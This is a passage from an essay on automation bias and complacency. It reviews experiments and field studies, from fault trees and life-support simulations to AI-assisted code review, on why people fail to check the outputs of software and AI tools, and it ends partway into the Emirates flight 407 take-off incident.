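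A list of a tool's rules can mislead when a rule's name is ambiguous. A manager using scheduling software could easily take "minimum staffing" to include the right mix of experience on each shift, when the software only counts the number of people. She might think of supervision, see that the staffing rule is satisfied, and conclude that the tool has covered it. She needs to know exactly what the rule tests. A reminder to consider supervision would not help, because she has already thought of it.

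The credibility explanation is that people trust the source. If a competent person drew the tree and left out the ignition, they may infer that ignition faults are rare. This reasoning is often sensible, since people who make diagrams and software usually include what matters most. The explanation is weaker for the 1978 experiment, because participants were told that the list was probably incomplete, and mechanics had better evidence about ignition faults than a psychologist's drawing. But a hospital ward manager who buys software from a specialist company has no such warning. She may think of the missing senior and assume that the company would have included supervision if it needed checking. That would be the strong form of automation bias, in which the user overrides evidence she has already seen.

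People also find possibilities easier to believe when somebody has spelled them out. Listing "a loose ignition cable, a worn spark plug or a damp distributor" makes a category seem larger than calling it "some other problem" does. This is close to the availability account, and it suggests that adding "other requirements may apply" to a rota would do very little. The students had, in effect, a line like that, and they put about 16 delays in it.

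In *Decision Making*, a chapter on judgement in space station missions, Fischhoff writes that people who generate options often neglect obvious ones and do not realise how much they have missed. This leaves them thinking they have analysed the problem more thoroughly than they have.

Fischhoff adds that problems of judgement like these generally persist when experimenters encourage people to work harder, raise the stakes or use better-educated subjects. A larger bonus did make people accept fewer wrong exits in the maze experiments, but those mazes had nothing missing, so anyone who tried harder could trace the path and find the wall. A manager with a bonus for good rotas would probably read the grid more carefully, but careful reading alone would not reveal a rule missing from it.

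Experience does not necessarily solve the problem either. Fischhoff concluded, from limited evidence, that experts think like everyone else unless they have had the conditions for learning judgement as a skill, such as prompt, unambiguous feedback. On most Thursday nights nothing goes wrong, with or without a senior nurse, so the manager gets no feedback when she misses the rule.

### An incomplete set of enemy plans

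Hayes, Larson and Ravinder report in *Weasel* a test in which military planners used a decision-support tool that left out a whole class of possibilities. The fault-tree experiments did not use a decision-support tool.

Before a battle, planners sketch a set of possible enemy plans. Each plan places enemy units on the map and gives them roles such as defending, delaying or waiting in reserve. The map is reduced to a grid. Corridors that troops can move along, called avenues of approach, run one way, and lines of easily defended ground run across them. Even a simple grid allows many arrangements of units.

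Hayes and colleagues had watched analysts do this by hand and found that even experts overlooked relevant plans. Some had trouble working through all the combinations while keeping every constraint in mind. Others held on to an assumption after the situation had changed, often without being aware of it. People therefore miss plans even without software, and the designers built Weasel partly to prevent this. The user sets assumptions about the enemy's forces, position and habits, and Weasel generates every arrangement that fits them. It is more systematic than most people, particularly when there are many combinations.

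A tool like Weasel generates every arrangement that fits its rules, so it will not miss a combination if its assumptions are right. But if a rule is wrong or missing, the resulting set will look just as complete. Weasel also leaves out by design any enemy plan that contradicts the intelligence reports. Some of these plans might be the most dangerous of all, so analysts still have to come up with them on their own.

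In the experiment, nine Army and nine Air Force personnel each prepared sets of enemy plans for three scenarios. Five had at least six years of military experience and counted as experts, and the other 13 counted as intermediates. In some trials they made their own plans before seeing Weasel's, and in others they saw Weasel's first. Everyone had a one-page list of the fixed rules Weasel followed. Two evaluators with Army experience scored each set of plans from 1 to 10, and their scores agreed closely.

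In the third scenario, Weasel's set was incomplete because none of its four plans had the enemy protecting every avenue of approach. The evaluators gave the set a very poor score.

Across all three scenarios, people produced better sets with Weasel than without it. The gain was clear among the intermediates, whose work rose to about the experts' level, but not among the experts. Even in the third scenario, average quality rose slightly, though the change was well within the range of chance (p = 0.51). Anyone who looked only at averages would conclude that the faulty suggestions had done no harm.

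The individual results were less reassuring. Working by hand, only one person, an intermediate, left out plans in which the enemy covers every approach. More people did so with Weasel's help. The paper first gives their number as three out of 18, but the next sentence mentions "the five who made the omission", and a later passage also counts five users who copied the mistake. Five seems more likely because it appears twice and the later breakdown adds up to it, but the paper does not explain the three.

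Neither number is strong evidence. If the two conditions were separate groups of 18, a gap of five to one or wider would arise by chance about 18% of the time on Fisher's exact test, and a gap of three to one or wider about 60% of the time. In fact, fewer than 18 people can have done this scenario by hand, because some participants saw Weasel's plans before making any of their own. The people who did it by hand also appear in the count with the tool.

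Five people left out this class of plans after seeing Weasel's set. If the count is right, they were three of the study's five experts and two of its 13 intermediates. None of the experts left it out when working by hand. With such small groups this could be chance, but it fits the result for the mechanics, and it gives no support to the hope that experienced users will fill in whatever a tool leaves out.

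However, the three experts may not have forgotten anything. They might have considered that the enemy could cover every approach and decided this was unlikely, partly because of Weasel's set. Participants explained their choices aloud after each scenario, which could have settled the question, but the paper does not report what these five people said.

Hayes and colleagues compare their result with the flight-planning experiments, where the computer suggested a single risky route. They suggest that an incomplete set of options may be a less dangerous kind of brittleness. This has some merit, because a planner who accepts four good enemy plans and misses a fifth still has four good plans, while a pilot who accepts the bad route has no good one. At least 13 of the 18 planners also included what Weasel had left out, so most were not misled.

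Their conclusion is about the quality of the sets, but planners make the sets to test their own side's options, usually against three to six enemy plans. In the system that includes Weasel, another program, Fox, searches for friendly plans that perform well against the chosen enemy plans in simulated battles. If none of these enemy plans covers every approach, Fox will never test a friendly plan against such a defence. Planners then see a friendly plan that succeeded in simulation, with no sign that this defence was left out. Hayes and colleagues did not study this later step, where an incomplete set could be the more dangerous kind after all.

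A rota is more like the risky route than the set of enemy plans, because the manager gets one rota and the ward follows it. The rules behind the rota are more like the set, because one missing rule about supervision affects every rota the software makes until somebody adds the rule.

### Clear schedules and clear algorithms

Designers might hope to solve the problem by making the software easier to understand. In *The Role of Algorithm and Result Comprehensibility of Automated Scheduling on Complacency*, Cegarra and Hoc (2008) examined two ways of doing this for manufacturing schedulers, who decide which jobs run on which machines and in what order. They saw a risk in the field's common suggestion that the machine build the schedule and people repair it when something changes, because earlier research had found that even experts who know a machine's limits may adopt its proposals without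 question.

Cegarra and Hoc distinguish understanding the result from understanding the algorithm. A schedule is comprehensible as a result if it follows the display conventions a scheduler expects. The algorithm is harder to understand when its complexity hides important constraints. Cegarra and Hoc then used how well people rescheduled as a sign of how complacent they were.

Schedules had to follow the scheduler's expectations to achieve good performance and limit complacency. Making the algorithm comprehensible led to poor performance because understanding it took too much effort.

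The finding about layout seems to contradict the studies of polished output, where people took a tidy display or a sensible-looking diagram as a reason to stop checking. The difference is probably whether the tidiness helps people see errors. A scheduler who always sees jobs in the same meaningful order can notice when one is out of place, but a uniform grid with a name in every cell looks tidy even when the names don't belong together.

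On the ward, a rota that listed each newly qualified nurse directly above her named senior would make Thursday's problem much easier to see. The manager would find one name on nights and the name below it on days, and could spot the mismatch without remembering the rule. Layout can make visible a constraint that people tend to forget, but only if the designer knows about it, so this rota would not help with a sixth requirement that nobody had thought of.

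The poor result for understanding the algorithm fits the view that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. A manager could spend days learning how a scheduling program searches through possible rotas. Some of that effort would also serve later rotas, but she would have to put in the time before seeing any benefit, and she has a ward to run. What she learned would also be mostly irrelevant. The search method doesn't explain the missing senior, since any method that followed the same four rules could produce the same Thursday night.

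The software may also apply a constraint that the user does not know about, and Cegarra and Hoc's work on rescheduling deals more directly with this case. If the manager spots the problem on Thursday and moves the senior nurse onto nights, she may break a limit that the program had applied, perhaps one on consecutive shifts. A person who repairs a schedule needs to know both what the software took into account and what it left out, and a complicated algorithm can make both hard to see.

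### Plans written by AI models

A scheduling program has a definite set of rules, which a determined user can find out. A person who asks an AI model for a rota, a travel itinerary or a project plan usually has no such rules to consult. The model combines the requirements the person typed with others drawn from its training, and the finished plan does not show which are which.

Having an AI model write the plan is an improvement in one respect, because general requirements are less likely to stay hidden. The scheduling program could not have suggested that newly qualified staff need supervision at night if the manager never mentioned it, but a model trained on large amounts of text about nursing may well do so.

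General knowledge about nursing doesn't include the local facts a plan depends on, such as which senior is responsible for which nurse on this ward, or that one of them is moving to days. Unless the manager includes these facts in her request, the plan can satisfy everything she asked for and everything that nurses generally recommend, and still fail on Thursday. It may even mention the importance of supervision, which would give her another reason to think it had dealt with supervision on this ward, just as ambiguity led her to think it had dealt with "minimum staffing".

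With the scheduling program, somebody enters the rules once, and the manager can look at the list whenever she likes. With an AI model, she has to remember and state her requirements each time, often in a hurry. If she forgets one when she writes the request, she is likely to overlook it again when she checks the answer, because she is relying on the same memory.

She could ask the model to list its assumptions, which might expose a plainly wrong one, such as that any two nurses can work together. But the list would also look finished, and it could be incomplete in the same way as the pruned fault trees. If people underestimate how likely the omitted causes are, even when warned that a fault tree is incomplete, then a list of seven sensible assumptions may make it harder for her to think of an eighth.

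Evidence from how people use AI-made work is suggestive but indirect. In Anthropic's sample of conversations, users questioned Claude less when it produced an artifact, and the drop was largest for pointing out missing context, as one would expect if gaps are harder to notice than errors. But users who had already explained their goal more fully may have left out less context.

In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people were better at judging lists and summaries when they had the full article than when they had an AI explanation. The article contains everything a summary ought to cover. A plan has no such source, because nobody has written down everything the ward needs on a Thursday night.

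## How a good track record reduces checking

Nobody has a complete list of what a ward needs, but its manager knows how earlier rotas turned out. If the software has caused no trouble for a year, she expects the next rota to be fine too and looks at it less closely. Learning from results like this is reasonable, and users often have no other way to find out how often a tool goes wrong. But a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems, especially if she only glanced at the earlier rotas.

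### What 50 good rotas show

Suppose the manager has used the software for 50 weeks and never found a bad rota. If a share p of all rotas is bad and she notices every bad one, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)<sup>50</sup>, which is 5% when p is 5.8%. At 95% confidence, the record is therefore compatible with any error rate up to about 5.8%, or one bad rota in 17. On this ward a full check is the better choice once more than about 4.6% of rotas are bad, so she cannot tell from 50 clean weeks whether to stop doing full checks.

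She is also unlikely to notice every bad rota. If she catches only one in five at a glance, a true error rate of about 29% would produce the same record as a rate of 5.8% would if she caught every one. The table shows the highest error rate compatible with a clean record, depending on what share of errors she notices.

| Rotas with no error found | She notices every error | She notices four in five | She notices one in five |
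|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 32% | 100% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 7.3% | 29% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.9% | 7.4% |

Someone who glances at ten rotas and finds no errors cannot rule out that all ten were bad. Even if she glances at 200 weekly rotas, nearly four years' worth, and finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 7.4%.

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be close to zero. The manager may also have other evidence, such as the experience of other wards with the same software. She will discover some errors even if she doesn't check, because a shift turns out to be a nurse short. But the lack of a senior nurse seldom has visible consequences, so that kind of error can go unrecorded for years.

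A track record is also most informative about weeks like the ones it covers. If only six of the 50 rotas put a newly qualified nurse on nights, the manager has seen the software handle that situation only six times. Even if she notices every error, six good results are compatible with an error rate of up to 39% in such weeks. The problem is worse with an AI assistant, because people use it for many different things. Fifty good emails are very little evidence of how well it plans a rota, and the developer may have replaced the model since the last email.

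Checking less also makes the record look better. Suppose 5% of rotas are bad, and a full check finds 80% of the bad ones while a glance finds 20%. If the manager switches from full checks to glances, she will find about one bad rota in every 100 instead of four. The software will seem to make a quarter as many mistakes, even though it has not changed. With one rota a week, she will find no bad rotas in about six years out of ten.

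*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes a similar process as a feedback loop. Good advice builds trust, and trust leads people to check less. If checking less has no bad consequences, which is likely with a reliable tool, people learn from this and check even less. A failure starts a second loop in the opposite direction, which the researchers expected to be much stronger. Their experiment supports the second loop better than the first.

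### Steady and varying reliability

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects how well people monitor automation. After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures than people using automation whose reliability varied.

The automation failed in both conditions, so the people who missed more failures were not relying on a perfect record. One explanation is that steady performance lets people settle on an expectation and stop revising it, while varying performance keeps them unsure what to expect. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently with either kind of automation. They could evidently see the failures, but they missed more when other tasks competed for their attention.

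In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. This makes sense if people who practice with a reliable tool mostly see it get things right.

### Recording what people check

Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin used a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system and recorded people's checking directly, instead of inferring it from what they accepted.

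The simulated system keeps oxygen, pressure and other conditions within range until something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor. An alarm then comes on and an automated aid displays a diagnosis. The operator can order a repair straight away or first look at the tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading is hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then stays visible for ten seconds. The researchers worked out in advance which readings an operator would need to verify each diagnosis, and compared these with the readings the operator opened.

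Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested 24 engineering students and excluded one who had not followed the procedure. All of them had heard that the diagnostic aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid diagnosed the first nine faults correctly, and during these the students opened an average of 60% of the relevant readings. At the end of the 100-minute session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students acted on it.

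The students who later followed the wrong diagnosis had already been checking less over the first nine faults, opening 49% of the relevant readings compared with 89% for those who later rejected it. As with the pilots who skipped the wind display, these students' incomplete checks did no harm while the advice was right.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a newer version of the simulation in two larger experiments. In the first, 42 engineering students each had one of three aids, and another 14 students worked without one. The simplest aid gave only a diagnosis, the next also listed what to do, and the most advanced carried out the repair once the student approved it. Each aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly before it got one wrong.

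These students checked much more thoroughly than those in the 2008 experiment. They opened 93.5% of the readings strictly necessary to confirm the diagnosis, and this share did not fall significantly over two hours. The 60% figure is not directly comparable because it covers all relevant readings. Students in the 2012 experiment did open fewer of the relevant readings over time, but they dropped the ones they didn't need. Manzey and colleagues regard this as an improvement in efficiency. A simple count of checks can therefore fall even though people continue to make the necessary ones.

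Students also checked somewhat less when checking took more effort. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough to verify the diagnosis, and 91.1% when they also had to adjust the system and see how it responded. Most of the shortfall came from students with the most advanced aid, who usually opened the readings but skipped the adjustments, perhaps because the aid normally did that kind of work for them.

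### Looking without noticing

Despite all this checking, 18 of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to diagnose. The kind of aid made no significant difference.

Eleven of those 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because something did not fit, while those who missed it spent about as long as usual. The two groups had spent equally long on each reading while the aid was still right, so their pace then could not have predicted who would miss the error.

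In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each of 88 students had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and asked what they had seen. Eleven students had accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, when it was much lower. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain why he had accepted its diagnosis.

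Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The three students may instead have noticed the low flow but misremembered it after accepting the diagnosis. That seems less likely because, in the first experiment, students who missed the error did not pause over the contradictory readings. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, all but four could recall every reading they had checked.

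This kind of error falls between weak automation bias, where people don't consult the evidence, and strong automation bias, where they override it. The four students consulted the evidence but apparently did not take it in. The ward manager could do the same with the seven night shifts. If the right pairs of names have been there every week, she may run her eye down the list as usual and move past Thursday without taking in the names. She would sincerely say that she had checked, and a log of her clicks would be consistent with that.

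### A long clean record and one early failure

The second experiment also tested the effect of a track record. Half the students saw five correct diagnoses before the wrong one at the end, and the other half saw 20. Within each half, some students also saw the aid fail at the start of the session. The table shows how many followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
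|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| One failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

Among students with no earlier failure, those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses made fewer errors than those who had seen five, though the difference is well within the range of chance. If people gradually stopped checking as good results accumulated, the students with the longer record should have done worse. The share of necessary readings that students opened did not fall significantly either, even though they said they trusted the aid more as the session went on.

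The result fits poorly with the idea that a growing record steadily reduces checking. Two hours may be too short, and Manzey and colleagues point out that these effects normally develop over months or years. The students had also been warned to check every diagnosis and knew they were in an experiment. The record may also have had most of its effect before the session started, since the aid had been right throughout the training and the students already trusted it quite highly when they began. If so, users may form their expectations from the first few outputs, and a long clean record may change those expectations little.

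A failure at the start had a clearer effect. Students who had seen one opened 97.4% of the necessary readings over the long session, compared with 92.0% for the others. About 5% of the students who had seen a failure followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 20% of the others. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence but needs repeating.

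The early failure also reduced the students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But they were still opening nearly all the necessary readings at the end. Anyone relying on a trust questionnaire would therefore have concluded that the effect of the failure was wearing off, when the students' checking had hardly changed.

### What people learn from a failure

The type of failure also matters. The aid in the 2008 experiment raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. During training, half the students saw it miss two of ten faults, while the other half saw it catch all ten. When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 80% of the students who had seen no misses failed to notice the problem, compared with 18% of those who had seen it miss faults.

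Students who had seen misses in training also looked at the system more often while no alarm was showing, opening about 19 readings a minute instead of 14. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other students and were just as likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper in which students saw wrong diagnoses during training instead. Those students checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely between alarms.

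People in these experiments learned which part of the aid could fail and checked that part. This was sensible given what they had seen, but it limits how much people learn from one failure. If the ward manager once finds an empty shift, she will probably look for empty shifts from then on, but she has no particular reason to start checking who is working with whom. To prepare her for a missing rule, someone would have to show her a rota that broke such a rule, and would need to know what sort of rule might be missing.

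The benefit of training also disappeared quickly, because the other group caught up after one real miss. When the aid missed a second fault, 22% of the students who had seen no misses in training failed to notice, compared with 18% of those who had. Training was valuable because it let students learn from a miss before an error counted. Each group had only about a dozen students, so the exact percentages mean little.

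Parasuraman and Manzey's review concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These results are compatible with that conclusion, since two of the 44 students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis still followed the next one. Every student in these experiments was warned that the aid could be wrong, and many followed a wrong diagnosis anyway. Seeing the aid fail had an effect beyond that of the warning.

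### Why rare errors are harder to find

A good record can make a check less effective even if the user keeps doing it. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for a tool in cluttered images of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, much as airport screeners look for knives and radiologists look for tumours. People missed the tool more often when it rarely appeared, even though looking for it was their only task. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

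When there is usually nothing to find, people seem to stop searching sooner, which is close to satisficing on a check. They also seem to want stronger evidence before reporting a find. In a later experiment, people who could correct their last answer caught many of their mistakes, which suggests that some of them had seen the target but responded too quickly. That would help a manager who can reopen a rota after approving it, provided she realises at once that something was wrong.

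The effect can be very large for the rarest targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) compares how often people found items that appeared at different rates. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted those 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

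At the reported detection rates, a rarer item can get through more often in total than a more common one. Suppose one item appears in 1% of 10,000 bags and another in 0.15%. Players would miss about eight of the 100 bags with the more common item and about 11 of the 15 with the rarer one. This is only a rough illustration, because it applies the average rate for each group of items to an item at the edge of that group. The effect also doesn't extend to extremely rare items, since an item that appeared once in 10,000 bags could get through at most once.

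If rotas work in the same way, the share of errors a check finds depends on how common errors are. A manager whose full check caught 80% of bad rotas when one in 20 was bad might catch a much smaller share when one in 500 is. Better software would still usually reduce the number of bad rotas on the ward, but by less than the fall in the software's errors suggests. Her record would also look even cleaner than it should, because she would miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

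The comparison is limited because the players knew which items to look for, while the manager may not think of the rule about senior nurses.

### How much checking would be right?

In 2000, Moray and Inagaki argued that a person counts as complacent only if they look at the system less often than an optimal observer would. They objected that, in most studies, researchers had diagnosed complacency without working out what that observer would do.

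Even an operator who checks instruments optimally will miss some faults. Suppose the operator has several instruments to watch, and the best policy is to look at one gauge once a minute. If a fault shows on that gauge for only 20 seconds, the operator will miss it about two times in three. A researcher who counted only the misses would call the operator complacent, even though the operator followed the best policy.

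The 1993 experiment is open to this objection. Its evidence of complacency is that people detected fewer failures when reliability was constant than when it varied, which does not show how often either group should have checked. The low-prevalence experiments also count misses. Someone who gives up sooner when targets are rare may be making good use of limited time, even if the extra misses would be alarming in a cancer clinic.

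*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a model that calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and measures how efficiently each person does so. When the researchers applied it to data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time. If they had been growing complacent as the automation kept working well, their monitoring should have become less efficient, so the researchers concluded that complacency did not explain their poor performance.

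The model also produced the odd result that the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was, so a good record would not have justified looking less in that simulation. This conflicts with the simple rule for when a check is worth making, in which fewer errors make each check less valuable. Whether a good record justifies less checking depends on which penalties a model includes, and there is no reason to expect those in a flight simulation to match those on a hospital ward.

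The life-support experiments partly answer the objection, because the researchers had worked out which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis. That gave them a standard for a complete check, but a complete check is not always the best use of someone's time. In the first 2012 experiment, one diagnosis in 19 was wrong. Ordering the wrong repair added roughly a minute of manual control, so catching every wrong diagnosis would have saved about three seconds per fault on average. Opening and reading two to four values probably took longer than that.

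Judged only by time, the students who skipped some readings may have been right to do so. In a real spacecraft, an extra minute without a working oxygen supply could do far more harm. The researchers had also told the students to verify every diagnosis, so those who opened only some of the readings did not follow instructions. Calling them complacent requires a judgement about how serious an error would be, which the experiments did not quantify.

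The objection is weaker against the finding that people looked at the readings without noticing what they showed. Students who opened every reading had already done most of the work of checking. Taking in what the readings showed would have required very little more effort, so it is hard to see how ignoring them could be optimal.

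## How workload, deadlines and shared responsibility affect checking at work

The students in the life-support experiments dealt with one fault at a time, in a session set aside for the purpose, with no colleague to rely on. People at work often have more of a tool's outputs than they have time to check, deadlines that are easier to meet by approving those outputs, and colleagues who check the same ones. Any of these can reduce checking, even when a person knows exactly how reliable the tool is.

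### More outputs than time to check them

Suppose a hospital employs one person to check the rotas of ten wards. As before, a full check costs £60 of her time and catches 80% of bad rotas, while a glance costs £5 and catches 20%. She has £600 worth of time a week, exactly enough for ten full checks. The hospital then assigns her another ten wards without giving her more time.

At best, she can now check nine rotas fully and glance at the other 11, which catches about 47% of the bad ones. If one rota in 20 is bad, she now misses about one bad rota every two weeks, up from about one every ten weeks. That is a fivefold increase, although the number of rotas has only doubled.

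*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers there submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges them into the main code. In June 2025 the chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests within a year.

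| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. On these figures, the number of pull requests that a person commented on rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

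Reviewers' workload seems to have affected checking more than complacency about AI did. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments. The comparison is not conclusive, because the company decided which pull requests to label and about 90% had the label by the end. Company policy also caused some of the decline, since late in the study the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

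### What a flat revert rate can hide

Less human review had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature there.

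He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and they warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Reverts are also a weak measure because developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem. Suppose 5% of changes have a serious fault and developers discover 40% of the faults, so they revert 2% of changes. If the share with faults rises to 8% but developers check less and discover only 25% of them, the revert rate is still 2%. Faults that take a year to surface would not appear in the study.

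The flat rate could equally mean that the drop in human checking did no harm. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the human reviews that disappeared may never have found much. In either case, less human checking would have been the right response. Somebody would have to examine a sample of merged changes closely and count the faults to tell these possibilities apart.

Code reviews also became less detailed across the 224 organisations covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). People consistently reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI use and 46% for the rest. Workload explains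 a decline in both groups more easily than trust in AI does, although some pull requests without traces may also contain AI-written code.

Studies of public code projects differ on how much review AI contributions get. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. Among these, contributions from people with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for human-only work. But according to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than human ones, even though projects merged them faster. Both findings can be true if reviewers discuss some AI contributions at length and ignore others. Comment counts may also overstate human review, because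 bots wrote about half of all comments at the company that He and colleagues studied.

### Deadlines that reward approval

The person who spends time on a check may not be the one who bears the loss it could prevent. Suppose a bad rota costs the ward £2,000, but the manager bears only a quarter of that because the trouble falls on whoever is in charge that night and some of the blame goes to the software. If one rota in 20 is bad, a full check is worth £80 to the ward but only £20 to her, and it still takes £60 of her time. A glance is worth £5 to her and takes £5 of her time.

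A deadline widens this gap. If she publishes the rota late, 20 nurses complain the same day and everyone knows it is her fault, but if she publishes a bad one on time, probably nothing happens. Even if she cares a great deal about safety, every immediate consequence gives her a reason to press "approve".

The target at the software company worked in a similar way. It counted merged pull requests, so a change added nothing while it waited for review and still counted if it caused trouble months later. The evidence that the target led people to approve more readily is weak. Output rose by only about 10% after the announcement, and most of the increase followed each developer's own use of AI. The study covered one company and had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the target's effect on reviewers from the effect of having twice as much to review.

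### What people say they check

O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 written accounts from a 2025 survey of researchers who write code, nearly all of them in the United States. Each person described one recent task and how they had decided whether the AI tool's output was acceptable. Of these accounts, 52.8% mentioned running the code, 22.5% inspecting its output and 19.4% reading it. Only 2.8% mentioned automated tests and 2.0% review by another person.

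Running code is quick and exposes errors that stop the program, but it is much less likely to expose an error that produces a believable wrong number, such as when a script silently drops patients with missing data. Of the 88 people who had used AI to fix a bug, 31 said their only check was running the code. One researcher said that the longer and more complicated the work became, "the less I read it".

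People's confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to which checks they reported or how many. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool (a correlation of 0.33) and in doing the task without it (0.30). Someone who had only run the code could therefore feel about as sure as someone who had also compared the results with a published example.

These accounts do not show how much people checked. A person who sums up a task in a few sentences may leave out a test they run every day. About a third of the same researchers said they regularly used code review in general, but only 2.0% mentioned a colleague in these accounts. They may skip review for AI-written code, or review may come later and they did not think of it as part of judging the tool. Nobody examined the code, so the survey cannot show whether the informal checks missed anything.

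O'Brien and colleagues adapted their questions from a 2025 survey by Lee and others (not the VArify team) of 319 knowledge workers, people who mainly handle information in their jobs. They report that workers who were more confident in the AI tool said they evaluated its output less critically, while those more confident in their own ability said they did so more. Lee's team also found that effort shifted from producing work to verifying and integrating the tool's output. The link between confidence and scrutiny is a correlation between answers the same people gave in one survey. If the tool was better at the tasks people trusted it with, checking less was sensible.

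### Two people watching the same screen

If two people check the same work and each independently misses 30 of every 100 errors, only nine will get past both. A second checker helps less if the two tend to miss the same errors, or if each looks less carefully because the other is there.

Psychologists call the loss of effort in groups social loafing. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched for brief flashes on a screen. Participants made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone.

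Skitka et al. (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether two-person crews make fewer automation-related errors than individuals. The NASA report appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs on a simple flight simulation. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick, watch several gauges, and press a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map. An automated aid announced when something needed a response.

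The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The researchers had warned everyone that it could make such errors and told them that the gauges and the map were always right. In the pairs, one student acted as pilot, handling the joystick and buttons, and the other acted as co-pilot. Both were responsible for monitoring, but the co-pilot also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

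On average, the two-person crews and the individuals missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. If crew members had caught unannounced events independently of each other, crews should have missed about 1.5 fewer events than individuals. Given how much scores varied, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a difference that large, but it could easily have failed to detect a benefit of half an error.

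Social loafing is one possible reason. But the co-pilots also had their multiplication to do, and both members of a pair were guided by the same aid, so they may have looked away from the gauges at the same moments. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The participants were also students, while real crews have trained to work together. Skitka mentions a companion study in which professional pilots flew in pairs and still made such errors, but no pilots flew alone for comparison.

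### Emirates flight 407

On the night of 20 March 2009, two pilots in Melbourne were preparing an Airbus A340 with 275 people on board for a flight to Dubai. In *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed their actions from the cockpit voice recording, interviews and documents.

The pilots used a laptop program to calculate the take-off speeds and engine thrust from the aircraft's weight, the weather and other data. The aircraft's flight computer gave the weight as 361.9 tonnes. The first officer meant to add one tonne for last-minute changes and enter 362.9, but he entered 262.9. The ATSB thinks he most likely pressed the 2 key instead of the 3 next to it. The program gave figures for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter, and he copied those figures and the wrong weight onto the paper flight plan.

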